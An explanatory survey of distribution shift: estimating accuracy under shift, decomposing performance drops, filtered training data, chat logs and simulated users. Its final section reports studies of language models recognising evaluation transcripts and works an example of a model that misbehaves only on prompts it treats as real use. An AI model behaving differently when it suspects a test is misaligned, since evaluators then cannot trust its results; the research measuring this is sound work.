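Estimating accuracy from agreement can fail when the networks rely on the same shortcut. If they all classify birds by the background, they will all give the same wrong answer for a waterbird over land. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation. When there was one, both relationships became curved and agreement was higher than accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high.

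### Subsets that pooling hides

Some researchers took the accuracy lines as evidence that spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models often gained in-distribution accuracy by using shortcuts that failed elsewhere, the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy should do worse out of distribution. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replies that averaging over very different cases can hide this pattern.

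The OODSelect method starts with a table recording which models classify which out-of-distribution cases correctly. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy. Checking every subset would be impossible, so the method gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. The researchers used 60% of the models to find the subsets, 20% to choose the settings and 20% to measure the final correlations.

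They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task. The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below:

| Out-of-distribution data | Cases in full set | Correlation in full set | Cases in subset | Correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
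| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

The paper also gives −0.60 for the same X-ray subset in another place. With 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.99.

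Finding a large subset that reverses the ranking of two models proves little by itself, because a reversal is possible whenever each model gets some images right that the other misses. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 images right and model B gets 80. They both get 60 right, A alone gets 10, B alone gets 20, and both miss 10. Removing the 20 images that only B gets right leaves 80 images, on which A scores 88% and B scores 75%.

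The negative correlations also held for models that had played no part in the selection, which is stronger evidence. They held less strongly when the researchers selected the subset using one family of network designs and tested it on another. Random subsets kept a positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases usually had correlations near zero, although some of these X-ray subsets reached −0.44. The selected cases were therefore more than a random or difficult sample.

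It is less certain whether spurious correlations caused the reversals. The X-ray subset had a larger share of patients recorded under "Pleural Other" (68%, compared with 61% in the full set), but this difference doesn't identify a shortcut. The X-ray collections also followed different annotation guidelines. If the new hospital labels some borderline scans differently, the models that learned the old rules best will score worst on those scans. AI-generated descriptions of the other subsets were inconsistent.

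Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that match images with text and had no specific training for these tasks. For these models, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against treating this as robustness, since the models' training data may have included both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, or neither.

In their preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling. In the conference abstract, they changed this to "can be", which fits the evidence better. An accuracy line can still correctly predict the average over the whole pool, but a developer who uses it to choose between models may pick the worse one if the deployment cases resemble the subset.

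### One churn model, two assumptions

The music streaming example shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. Leest and colleagues tested two methods on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. They measured its performance by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of leavers that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all leavers)

Optimal transport treats a change in the records as a change in how the company records the same people, whereas importance weighting treats it as a change in the population. Optimal transport pairs deployment records with labelled reference records to minimize the total distance between them, as in the Wasserstein distance, and gives each deployment record its partner's label.

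The researchers simulated a change in behaviour by sampling more of the less active users, and a failed join by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero. They also combined the two. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 repetitions:

| | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
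| Join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The invented figures from earlier show why the reversal happens. At first, 20% of subscribers were inactive, and 60% of the inactive subscribers left, compared with 10% of the others. A model that flags everyone recorded as inactive has an F1 of 2 × 12/(20 + 20), or 0.60. The share recorded as inactive then rose to 60%.

If subscribers really have stopped listening, 36% of all subscribers are flagged and leave, and 40% leave in total, so the F1 rises to 2 × 36/(60 + 40), or 0.72. If the join has failed, only 16% are flagged and leave, and 20% leave in total, so the F1 falls to 2 × 16/(60 + 20), or 0.40. Importance weighting triples the weight of each inactive reference record, so its estimate is 0.72 in both cases, which is 0.32 too high if the join has failed. Optimal transport moves active reference records to zero but keeps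 their labels, so its estimate is 0.40 in both cases, which is 0.32 too low if subscribers have stopped listening.

When both changes happened at once in the experiment, assuming that the F1 score stayed the same gave the lowest error. This may be because the changes moved the score in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, as they would in the invented example.

### Reproducing both kinds of change

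Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change separately on old records with known labels. They first apply the recording faults to these records, then reweight them to match the current population. The model's performance on the adjusted records is an estimate of its current performance.

For the first step, the company has to log how it produced each feature. The researchers cover six kinds of fault:

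- For a missing field or a failed join, the company needs a flag showing which records the fault affected. It can then blank out the same share of old records and fill the gaps as its software normally does.
- For an out-of-date summary or a delay in processing events, it needs the age of the data or the length of the delay, along with enough history to recalculate the old features with the same delay.
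- For a changed conversion rule or a software update, it needs the original inputs alongside the resulting features, and, for an update, the version that processed each record.

The weights must come from features that the faults did not affect. If a join fails at random, the company can also use the activity of users whose join succeeded. In the example, 20% of those users would still be inactive, which would show that the population had not changed. Weighting also works only if the old data cover the current population and users with the same values of the unaffected features are otherwise distributed as before. If all the activity data are out of date, weighting by age and country can't reveal that people of the same age in the same country now listen less.

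The researchers tested this on the churn data, loan records, trip durations and the twelve publicly available data sets in TableShift, a benchmark of data in table form. The populations differed naturally between the reference and deployment data, and the researchers added the faults. The table shows a selection of the average errors in estimated F1:

| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
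|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn, missing data | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.068 |
| Churn, out-of-date data | 0.114 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| Churn, changed rules | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| TableShift, missing data | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| Loans, missing data | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 |

The combined method usually had the lowest error, but for missing data in the loan records, assuming no change gave a slightly lower error. The remaining churn errors of about 0.07 to 0.09 are large enough to hide a moderate decline in performance.

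The company can also estimate how much repairing a fault would help by running the test again without that fault and comparing the two scores. For missing data in the churn records, the average error in the estimated gain was 0.016 with population weights and 0.024 without them. Weighting reduced this error for every combination of data set, type of fault and performance measure in the study.

A simulated twelve-week deployment shows how these estimates might be useful. Labels arrived after 37 days, and the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would barely have helped. Correcting a payment conversion would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the currency units would have helped by far the most, but the test without population weights suggested that this repair would do slight harm. In week 12, refreshing the out-of-date activity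 data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the people who left.

The combined method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall would have happened even without the added faults, and the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled at the same time. The researchers did not establish the cause. If people with the same recorded features had become more likely to leave, no one could have detected the change from the logs or the weights before the labels arrived.

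The researchers simulated all the faults in these experiments, and in the main tests they assumed the company had correctly identified every one. In a test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate when some of the faults went unidentified. The combined method still beat importance weighting on average for every data set and measure, as long as at least one of the four had been identified. The researchers did not test what happens when a company identifies the wrong fault, or whether real companies keep good enough logs to use the method.

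## Tracing a performance drop to its cause

Once some deployment labels arrive, a developer can measure the loss on deployment data directly. If it has risen, the right response depends on the cause. If deployment has more of the difficult cases already in the training data, reweighting the old records may be enough. If the training data lack a kind of case, the developer has to collect examples of it. Under concept shift, the developer needs new labels, or new features that account for the change. A few hundred labelled deployment cases are often too few to train a new model, but they can help identify the cause.

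### Splitting the rise into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in loss by changing one thing at a time. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on training cases with input x, measured on held-out records, and let R_Q(x) be its average loss on deployment cases with the same input. The two risks are then:

R(f, P) = Σ P(x) · R_P(x)

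R(f, Q) = Σ Q(x) · R_Q(x)

They differ both in how common each input is and in the loss at each input. The losses can be compared only at inputs that occur in both data sets, because R_P(x) has no meaning for an input that never occurs in training. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a distribution S of inputs common to both. (This S is a distribution, not the selection variable from earlier sections.) Adding and subtracting the average losses on S gives:

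R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = [Σ S(x) · R_P(x) − Σ P(x) · R_P(x)] + Σ S(x) · [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)] + [Σ Q(x) · R_Q(x) − Σ S(x) · R_Q(x)]

The first term moves from the training inputs to the shared inputs, the second changes the labels while the inputs stay fixed, and the third moves on to the deployment inputs. Suppose there are only two kinds of case:

| | Share in training | Loss in training | Share in S | Share in deployment | Loss in deployment |
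|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Kind B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The average loss is 0.14 in training and 0.34 in deployment. On S, it is 0.20 with the training losses and 0.25 with the deployment losses. The rise of 0.20 therefore splits into 0.06 from moving from the training data to S, 0.05 from switching to the deployment losses on S, and 0.09 from moving from S to the deployment data.

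The shares in S come from a formula that favours inputs common in both data sets:

S(x) ∝ P(x) · Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

Here both kinds get 0.8 × 0.2/1 = 0.16, so each makes up half of S. A developer can't collect records from S but can imitate it by weighting existing records. If the training and deployment batches are the same size, each training record's weight is the domain classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment record's weight is the probability that it came from training. A training record of kind B has a weight of 0.8 and one of kind A has 0.2, so the two kinds have equal total weight. These weights never exceed 1, whereas the density ratio can reach the hundreds. If the two data sets barely overlap, though, a few records will still supply most of the total weight.

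Cai and colleagues associate the first term with familiar but difficult cases that have become more common, and the third with cases that are rare or absent in training. They warn that the division between these two terms is partly arbitrary. The example illustrates this, since both terms measure the effect of moving 30% of the cases from kind A to kind B, and the third is larger only because it uses B's new loss of 0.4 instead of the old 0.3. Kind B made up a fifth of the training data, so the third term's 0.09 is not a sign of unseen cases.

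### Census records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tried the method on shifts whose cause they partly controlled. The table gives the points of accuracy lost to each term:

| Training data and deployment data | Training inputs to S | Change of label given input | S to deployment inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in West Virginia, then Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
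| Employment, people aged 25 or under, then everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, too many people aged 25 or under, then everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, features matched across periods | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the researchers deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method correctly attributed most of the loss to a change in employment among people with the same recorded inputs. The standard error of that term was about one point. A new model, also trained only on people in West Virginia but with education as an input, reached 70% in Maryland.

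In the second row, the training data contained nobody over 25. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In the third row, the data contained some older people but too few, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The third term was again the largest, so a developer who looked only at the largest term would have wrongly concluded that new data were needed. Checking whether the training set already contained older people would have corrected the mistake.

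The last two rows concern models that identify land use. The researchers trained them on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They applied the decomposition to the features that each network had learned, not to the pixels. One network was trained in the standard way, and the other with DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that a domain classifier can't use to tell the two periods apart. DANN greatly reduced the drop from changed inputs, but the total drop fell only from 7.4 points to 7.0, of which 5.3 now came from a change in the relation between features and labels. This can happen if one type of land use has become more common. When the features have the same distribution in both periods but the labels don't, the chance of a label given the features must have changed. Both networks used the same images and labels, so whether a drop counts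 as concept shift depends on which features the developer conditions on.

### How often concept shift dominates

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the decomposition on a larger scale. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular data sets. Three use US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently moved or has public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The researchers trained more than 86,000 model configurations from 22 learning methods and compared accuracy in one state, city or year with accuracy in another.

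Among pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%, although the paper's introduction gives the first figure as 80%. The paper gives 169 both as the number of possible pairs and as the number with a drop above 8 points. The number of pairs behind these percentages is therefore unclear, but it is probably smaller than 169, because one of the selected pairs lost only 6.4 points and neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is a whole number.

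For seven pairs, the researchers also plotted each model's accuracy on the training source against its accuracy on the deployment data. The table includes the R² of each accuracy line:

| Task and pair | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
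| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

On many image data sets, the accuracy line had an R² above 0.98. In these pairs it was weak whenever concept shift caused most of the loss, and the ranking of the learning methods also changed from pair to pair. A developer who chose the model that scored best in the original setting could easily have chosen the wrong one for the new setting. However, the line did not steadily weaken as the share of concept shift grew. Among the first five pairs, the taxi data had the largest share and the highest R², while the accident data had the smallest share and almost no line. The researchers picked these pairs to show a range of shifts, and they created the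 last one by changing the mix of ages.

Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out much of the information that determines the label. A census record omits many things that affect income, whereas a photograph usually contains whatever a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, later examined 7,650 shifts in three tabular data sets and again found concept shift to be more prevalent, while changes in the inputs dominated in image data. Two of its four authors had also worked on WhyShift, so its result extends the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it.

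Nor does concept shift dominate every comparison within a table. Liu and colleagues also measured relative regret, which compares a model's error in deployment with the lowest error that a model of the same type could achieve there:

relative regret = error of the old model on Q / lowest achievable error on Q − 1

If the old model is wrong on 15% of deployment cases and the best possible model on 12%, the relative regret is 25%. A high error with low regret means that the new cases are hard for any model, not that the old model has learned the wrong relation. On five benchmarks often used to compare demographic groups, regret was low when a model trained on the largest group was tested on the smallest. The differences between states and cities in WhyShift produced much higher regret.

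### Hidden variables

The Maryland experiment shows how a change in who is in the data can be mistaken for a change in how people's characteristics affect employment. Suppose that, among people of a certain age, 30% of those without a degree and 80% of those with one have a job, in both states. In the training state 20% of these people have degrees, and in the deployment state 60% do. If the model's only input is age, the chance that someone of this age has a job rises from 40% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80) in the training state to 60% (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80) in the deployment state. The decomposition would attribute this rise to concept shift, although a degree affects employment in the same way in both states.

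The model predicts that nobody of this age has a job, so its accuracy falls from 60% in the training state to 40% in the other state. If the developer adds education to the inputs, the concept shift becomes covariate shift. The best rule is then to predict a job only for people with degrees, which is right 72% of the time in the training state and 76% in the other, so accuracy no longer drops.

The hidden variable might have the same distribution in both populations. If both states had the same share of graduates but the training survey reached few of them, the recorded data would look the same as in this example. The cause would then be biased selection, as with the loan officers' unrecorded impressions, and the developer might waste time looking for differences between the two job markets.

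Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe the general case. Let U be an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the label. The recorded distribution is:

P(x, y) = Σ P(u) · P(x, y | u)

Even if P(x, y | u) stays the same, a change in P(u) can alter P(x), P(y), P(y | x) and P(x | y) at once. Assuming either pure covariate shift or pure label shift would then be wrong.

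Such a variable can reverse the apparent effect of an input. In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the outcome rose with the input within every environment (a source of data, such as one hospital or state). But U differed so much between environments that a model trained on the pooled records learned the opposite relationship. Giving the model summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their average, corrected this. Adding a feature related to U improved the predictions further.

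In a study of 16 tabular data sets by Nastl and Hardt, models that used every available input performed better than models restricted to inputs that plausibly cause the outcome, both in the setting they were trained in and in other settings. This result had puzzled researchers. It may arise because the extra inputs can serve as proxies for hidden variables, as Reddy and colleagues argue.

Liu and colleagues looked for a missing variable in their income data. They trained one model on California and another on Puerto Rico, weighted both towards inputs found in both places, and fitted a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differed most. They differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Labelling 250 more Puerto Rican records from this group improved accuracy more than labelling 250 random ones.

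The researchers guessed that language mattered in these jobs, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's proficiency in English, the loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same feature did not help significantly in South Dakota, where the first version of the paper had attributed 65% of a 9.9-point drop to concept shift.

The improvement in Puerto Rico does not prove that language explains the difference in income. If people in California who speak little English tend to earn less, a model trained there will predict low incomes for most people in Puerto Rico. Those predictions would be more accurate even if the real reason for the low incomes were a weaker local economy, because English proficiency would then be a proxy for where people live. The researchers describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

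### Attributing the loss to separate mechanisms

"The inputs changed" is not a very useful diagnosis when there are fifty inputs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the change more finely with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor, or mechanism, for each variable:

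P(all variables) = product of P(variable | its direct causes)

If age affects blood pressure and both affect the risk of death, the mechanisms are the distributions of age, of blood pressure given age, and of death given both. When only the age distribution changes, the overall distribution of blood pressure changes too, but this method attributes the whole effect to age.

The method reweights the training records to estimate what the loss would be if some mechanisms switched to their deployment versions while the rest stayed as they were in training. Each record's weight is the product of the density ratios for the switched mechanisms. To estimate the ratio for blood pressure given age, for example, the developer trains two domain classifiers, one that receives both variables and one that receives only age, and divides the first classifier's odds that the record came from deployment by the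 second's.

The effect of switching one mechanism can depend on which others have already changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages each mechanism's effect over every order in which the mechanisms could change. In the example with kinds A and B, there are two mechanisms and two orders:

| What changes first | Rise due to the inputs | Rise due to the label given the input |
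|---|---|---|
| The inputs | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| The label given the input | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The averages add up to the total change, and an unchanged mechanism contributes zero. A contribution can be negative if a change made the model's task easier. The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism, so ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations and larger graphs require approximations.

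Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some older patients to create a known shift, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the rise by 36.6%. This need not match the 29.5% attributed to age, because retraining produced a different model.

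They also examined tumour classifiers on tissue slides from five hospitals. The method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images rather than in how pathologists label a given image. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues' contrast between images and tables, although it comes from a single data set.

The method relies on the developer to supply the right graph, and the direction of the arrows generally can't be determined from the two environments' data. For example, the error rate of the hospital classifier with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity rose from 10% to 14% when the share of ill patients fell from 50% to 10%. Illness affects the scan, so the correct graph attributes all 4 points to the change in how common the illness is. If the developer instead draws the arrow the other way, treating the classifier's flag as the input that determines illness, the method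 attributes a rise of 14.6 points to concept shift and a fall of 10.6 points to the change in inputs. These also add up to 4, so the developer can't detect the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the developer has recorded every variable in the graph. If education is missing, their method attributes its effect on employment to the mechanism for employment, just as the simpler decomposition attributes it to concept shift.

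### Why methods give different shares

Even with complete data and no statistical error, the example has several defensible answers. Concept shift accounts for 40% of the rise if the inputs change first, 10% if they change second and 25% if the developer averages the two. None of these figures is more correct than the others. Part of the rise occurs only because kind B became both more common and more difficult, and each method divides that part differently.

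The route through S also gives 25%, but it matches the Shapley value only because the shares of A and B are mirror images. If the training shares were 0.9 and 0.1 and deployment were evenly split, kind B would have a weight of 30% under the average of the two distributions and 21% under S. Another definition that Cai and colleagues consider, proportional to the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), would give it 17%. The concept-shift terms would be 0.030, 0.021 and 0.017, respectively. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice. The finding that concept shift usually dominates in WhyShift would probably hold under a different rule too, but the exact count could change, because concept shift accounted for between 50% and 60% of the loss in 17% of the pairs, and some of these could fall below half.

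Later methods break each part down further. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) first separates the change in a set of baseline variables, the change in the other inputs given those variables, and the change in the outcome given all of them. It then estimates how much of each conditional change particular subsets of variables can explain.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If the loss rises by 0.1 for half of the shared cases and falls by 0.1 for the other half, the concept-shift term is zero, although the model now serves half of the people worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a framework that tests whether either type of shift has caused a large decline in any subgroup, and then looks for the variables that explain the decline. An expert has to choose the minimum subgroup size and the minimum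 decline worth finding in advance. SHIFT's overall split changes the inputs first, so for kinds A and B it would report 0.12 and 0.08.

### Inputs that the two data sets do not share

The comparison on S covers only inputs that occur in both data sets. In the experiment that trained only on people aged 25 or under, the concept-shift term was almost exactly zero, which shows that young people had similar chances of employment in both data sets. The term does not measure concept shift among older people, because the training data contain no records of older people to compare with those in deployment. All of the loss on their records goes into the third term.

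Zhang and colleagues' method requires that every value a mechanism can produce in deployment was also possible in training. Otherwise, the weights become infinite. Cai and colleagues' method can run even when the training and deployment data overlap only partly, but it is invalid when they don't overlap at all.

Overlap can vanish for trivial reasons, as in the earlier example of records that include a date. A perfect domain classifier would then give every record a weight of zero. The developer can leave the date out and compare the remaining features, but the date then becomes a hidden variable. If incomes or diseases have changed over time among people with the same recorded features, that change will appear in the decomposition as concept shift.

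## Language models: training data, test prompts and real use

Developers train a language model in stages and select or create the data differently at each one, so the model has no single training distribution. The first stage trains it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of web pages and other documents. Later stages use example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and tasks that a program can score. The deployment distribution consists of what users type and, for an agent (a model that takes actions such as editing files), the files, websites and error messages it encounters.

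### Filtered web text

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text, use simple rules to discard pages, remove near-duplicates and often keep only the pages that a quality classifier rates highly. Each filter is a selection rule. One deletes every page that contains a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually indicate code, so a developer who wants the model to write code needs another source of examples.

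Small differences between filters leave detectable traces in the text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which collection a passage came from. It was right for 74.8% of new passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections with similar filters, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the model scored about 87% and two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Formatting explained part of the model's accuracy, which fell to 72% when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar marks, and to 66% when another model rewrote the passages without unnecessary formatting.

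A classifier can succeed by using trivial differences, such as the traces left by image resizing, so Mansour and Heckel also tested whether the differences affect a model trained on the text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between, so lower is better. On new RefinedWeb text, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 46.1, compared with 35.1 for one trained on RefinedWeb.

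Filtering for quality can widen the gap. FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, consists mostly of educational and scientific pages. On a benchmark that includes code, Reddit and Twitter, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 66.3 (lower is better), compared with 54.3 for FineWeb and 41.2 for an equal amount of text drawn from all seven collections in the study. These models were very small, and perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. A filter could make a model better at answering science questions even if it made the model worse at predicting Reddit posts.

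### Annotators, synthetic prompts and practice tasks

Web pages rarely look like a request followed by a helpful answer, so developers also need example conversations. They can hire people to write prompts or have another model generate them. A person paid to write a prompt has to invent a need, unlike a user, who already has one and often has a document to paste in.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, compared such collections with logs of real conversations. The length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the last column gives the share of user messages that an automatic filter flagged as toxic:

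| Collection | Source of the prompts | Average prompt length | Exchanges per conversation | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 1.0 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 1.0 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourcing | 33 | 2.3 | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot users | 70 | 2.0 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Chatbot users | 296 | 2.5 | 6.05% |

A model trained only on Alpaca or Dolly would have had no follow-up questions in its training data. The two logs also differ from each other. WildChat's average prompt length depends heavily on some very long prompts, as the standard deviation of 1,609 tokens shows.

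Annotators also compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind that annotators prefer. These preferences are labels, so if users would choose differently between the same two answers, this is concept shift. For example, an annotator with a few minutes for each comparison may choose the program that looks tidier, while the user who asked for a program can run it to see whether it works.

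In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. If a program computes the score, the developer has to favour tasks it can check, such as maths problems with known answers and coding problems with automatic tests. Users also bring tasks that no program can check, such as deciding whether software is worth rewriting.

Practice tasks can also be much shorter than real ones. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, it will make at least one in about 5% of 50-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI argues that an evaluation should match both the distribution and the length of tasks in deployment. After several incidents, it had paused internal use of a new model and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that improving on these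 tests led to safer behaviour in production.

### Who appears in the chat logs

Logs of real conversations are also selected samples. WildChat's million conversations come from two free chatbots that its creators ran between April 2023 and May 2024. Visitors didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted anonymity. They had to agree to the release of their conversations, which left out anyone with a confidential document. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, about 62% concerned writing and 7% coding. Logs from a tool for programmers would probably have different proportions.

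The records are not independent either. Zhao and colleagues found that one text for getting around the chatbot's restrictions appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. A random split would put copies of it in both the training and test sets.

Other services attract different requests. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots with web search, found that its users' prompts were about a tenth as long as those in a larger version of WildChat. The paper attributes this to different intentions, since people with a search tool more often ask for current information. In one analysis in *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection covering five chatbots, 72% of the conversations came from ChatGPT and fewer than 1% from Claude, so an average over all the conversations would mostly describe ChatGPT's users.

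Researchers often narrow the logs further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only WildChat's English conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These choices suit a study of ordinary failures, but a failure rate from this sample would not apply to all WildChat users.

Even so, researchers can use logs to find gaps in a benchmark. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real questions and found that the benchmarks concentrated heavily on one topic, while the questions covered many. A model could therefore gain several points on the benchmarks without improving on most of what people ask.

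### Simulated users

Because real conversations are hard to obtain, some developers train and test assistants with another model playing the user. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 24 such simulators match real people. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted each user's goal, and had every simulator pursue the same goals in new conversations.

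A language model then described each user's behaviour, including how the user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
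| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The first row shows how much of the divergence comes from sampling and ordinary differences between people. On coding, even the best simulators diverged from real users by about nine times that amount. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

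The result, like any distance, depends on the features being compared. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary. Some of the measured gap may also come from the assistant. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a newer model, Qwen3.5, and people react differently to different answers. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference in assistants, so it can't show how large the effect is.

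### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that can distinguish test prompts from users' prompts is acting as a domain classifier for the two data sets. Its test results are then weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment, because it may respond differently to prompts that look like tests.

Let t be the share of prompts that a model treats as tests, a its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts, and b its rate on the rest. Then:

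overall rate of misbehaviour = t · a + (1 − t) · b

Suppose that a model treats 99% of prompts as tests during testing and 5% in real use, and that it never misbehaves on those prompts but does so on 2% of the others. Its rate of misbehaviour is then 0.02% in testing and 1.9% in real use, or 95 times as high. If the model misbehaved equally often on both kinds of prompt, recognising the test would make no difference. But when it treats nearly all the prompts in a test as tests, the results provide almost no information about how often it misbehaves on other prompts, even after reweighting.

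Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts; guessing would give 0.5. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

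These scores partly reflect how the researchers built the comparison. In one experiment, every model was more likely to classify a real conversation as real if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. Overall, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. If most of the real transcripts come from one company's model, a classifier can score well partly by recognising that model's style.

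The wording of the question also affected the answers. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the interaction, but usually did when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain real work.

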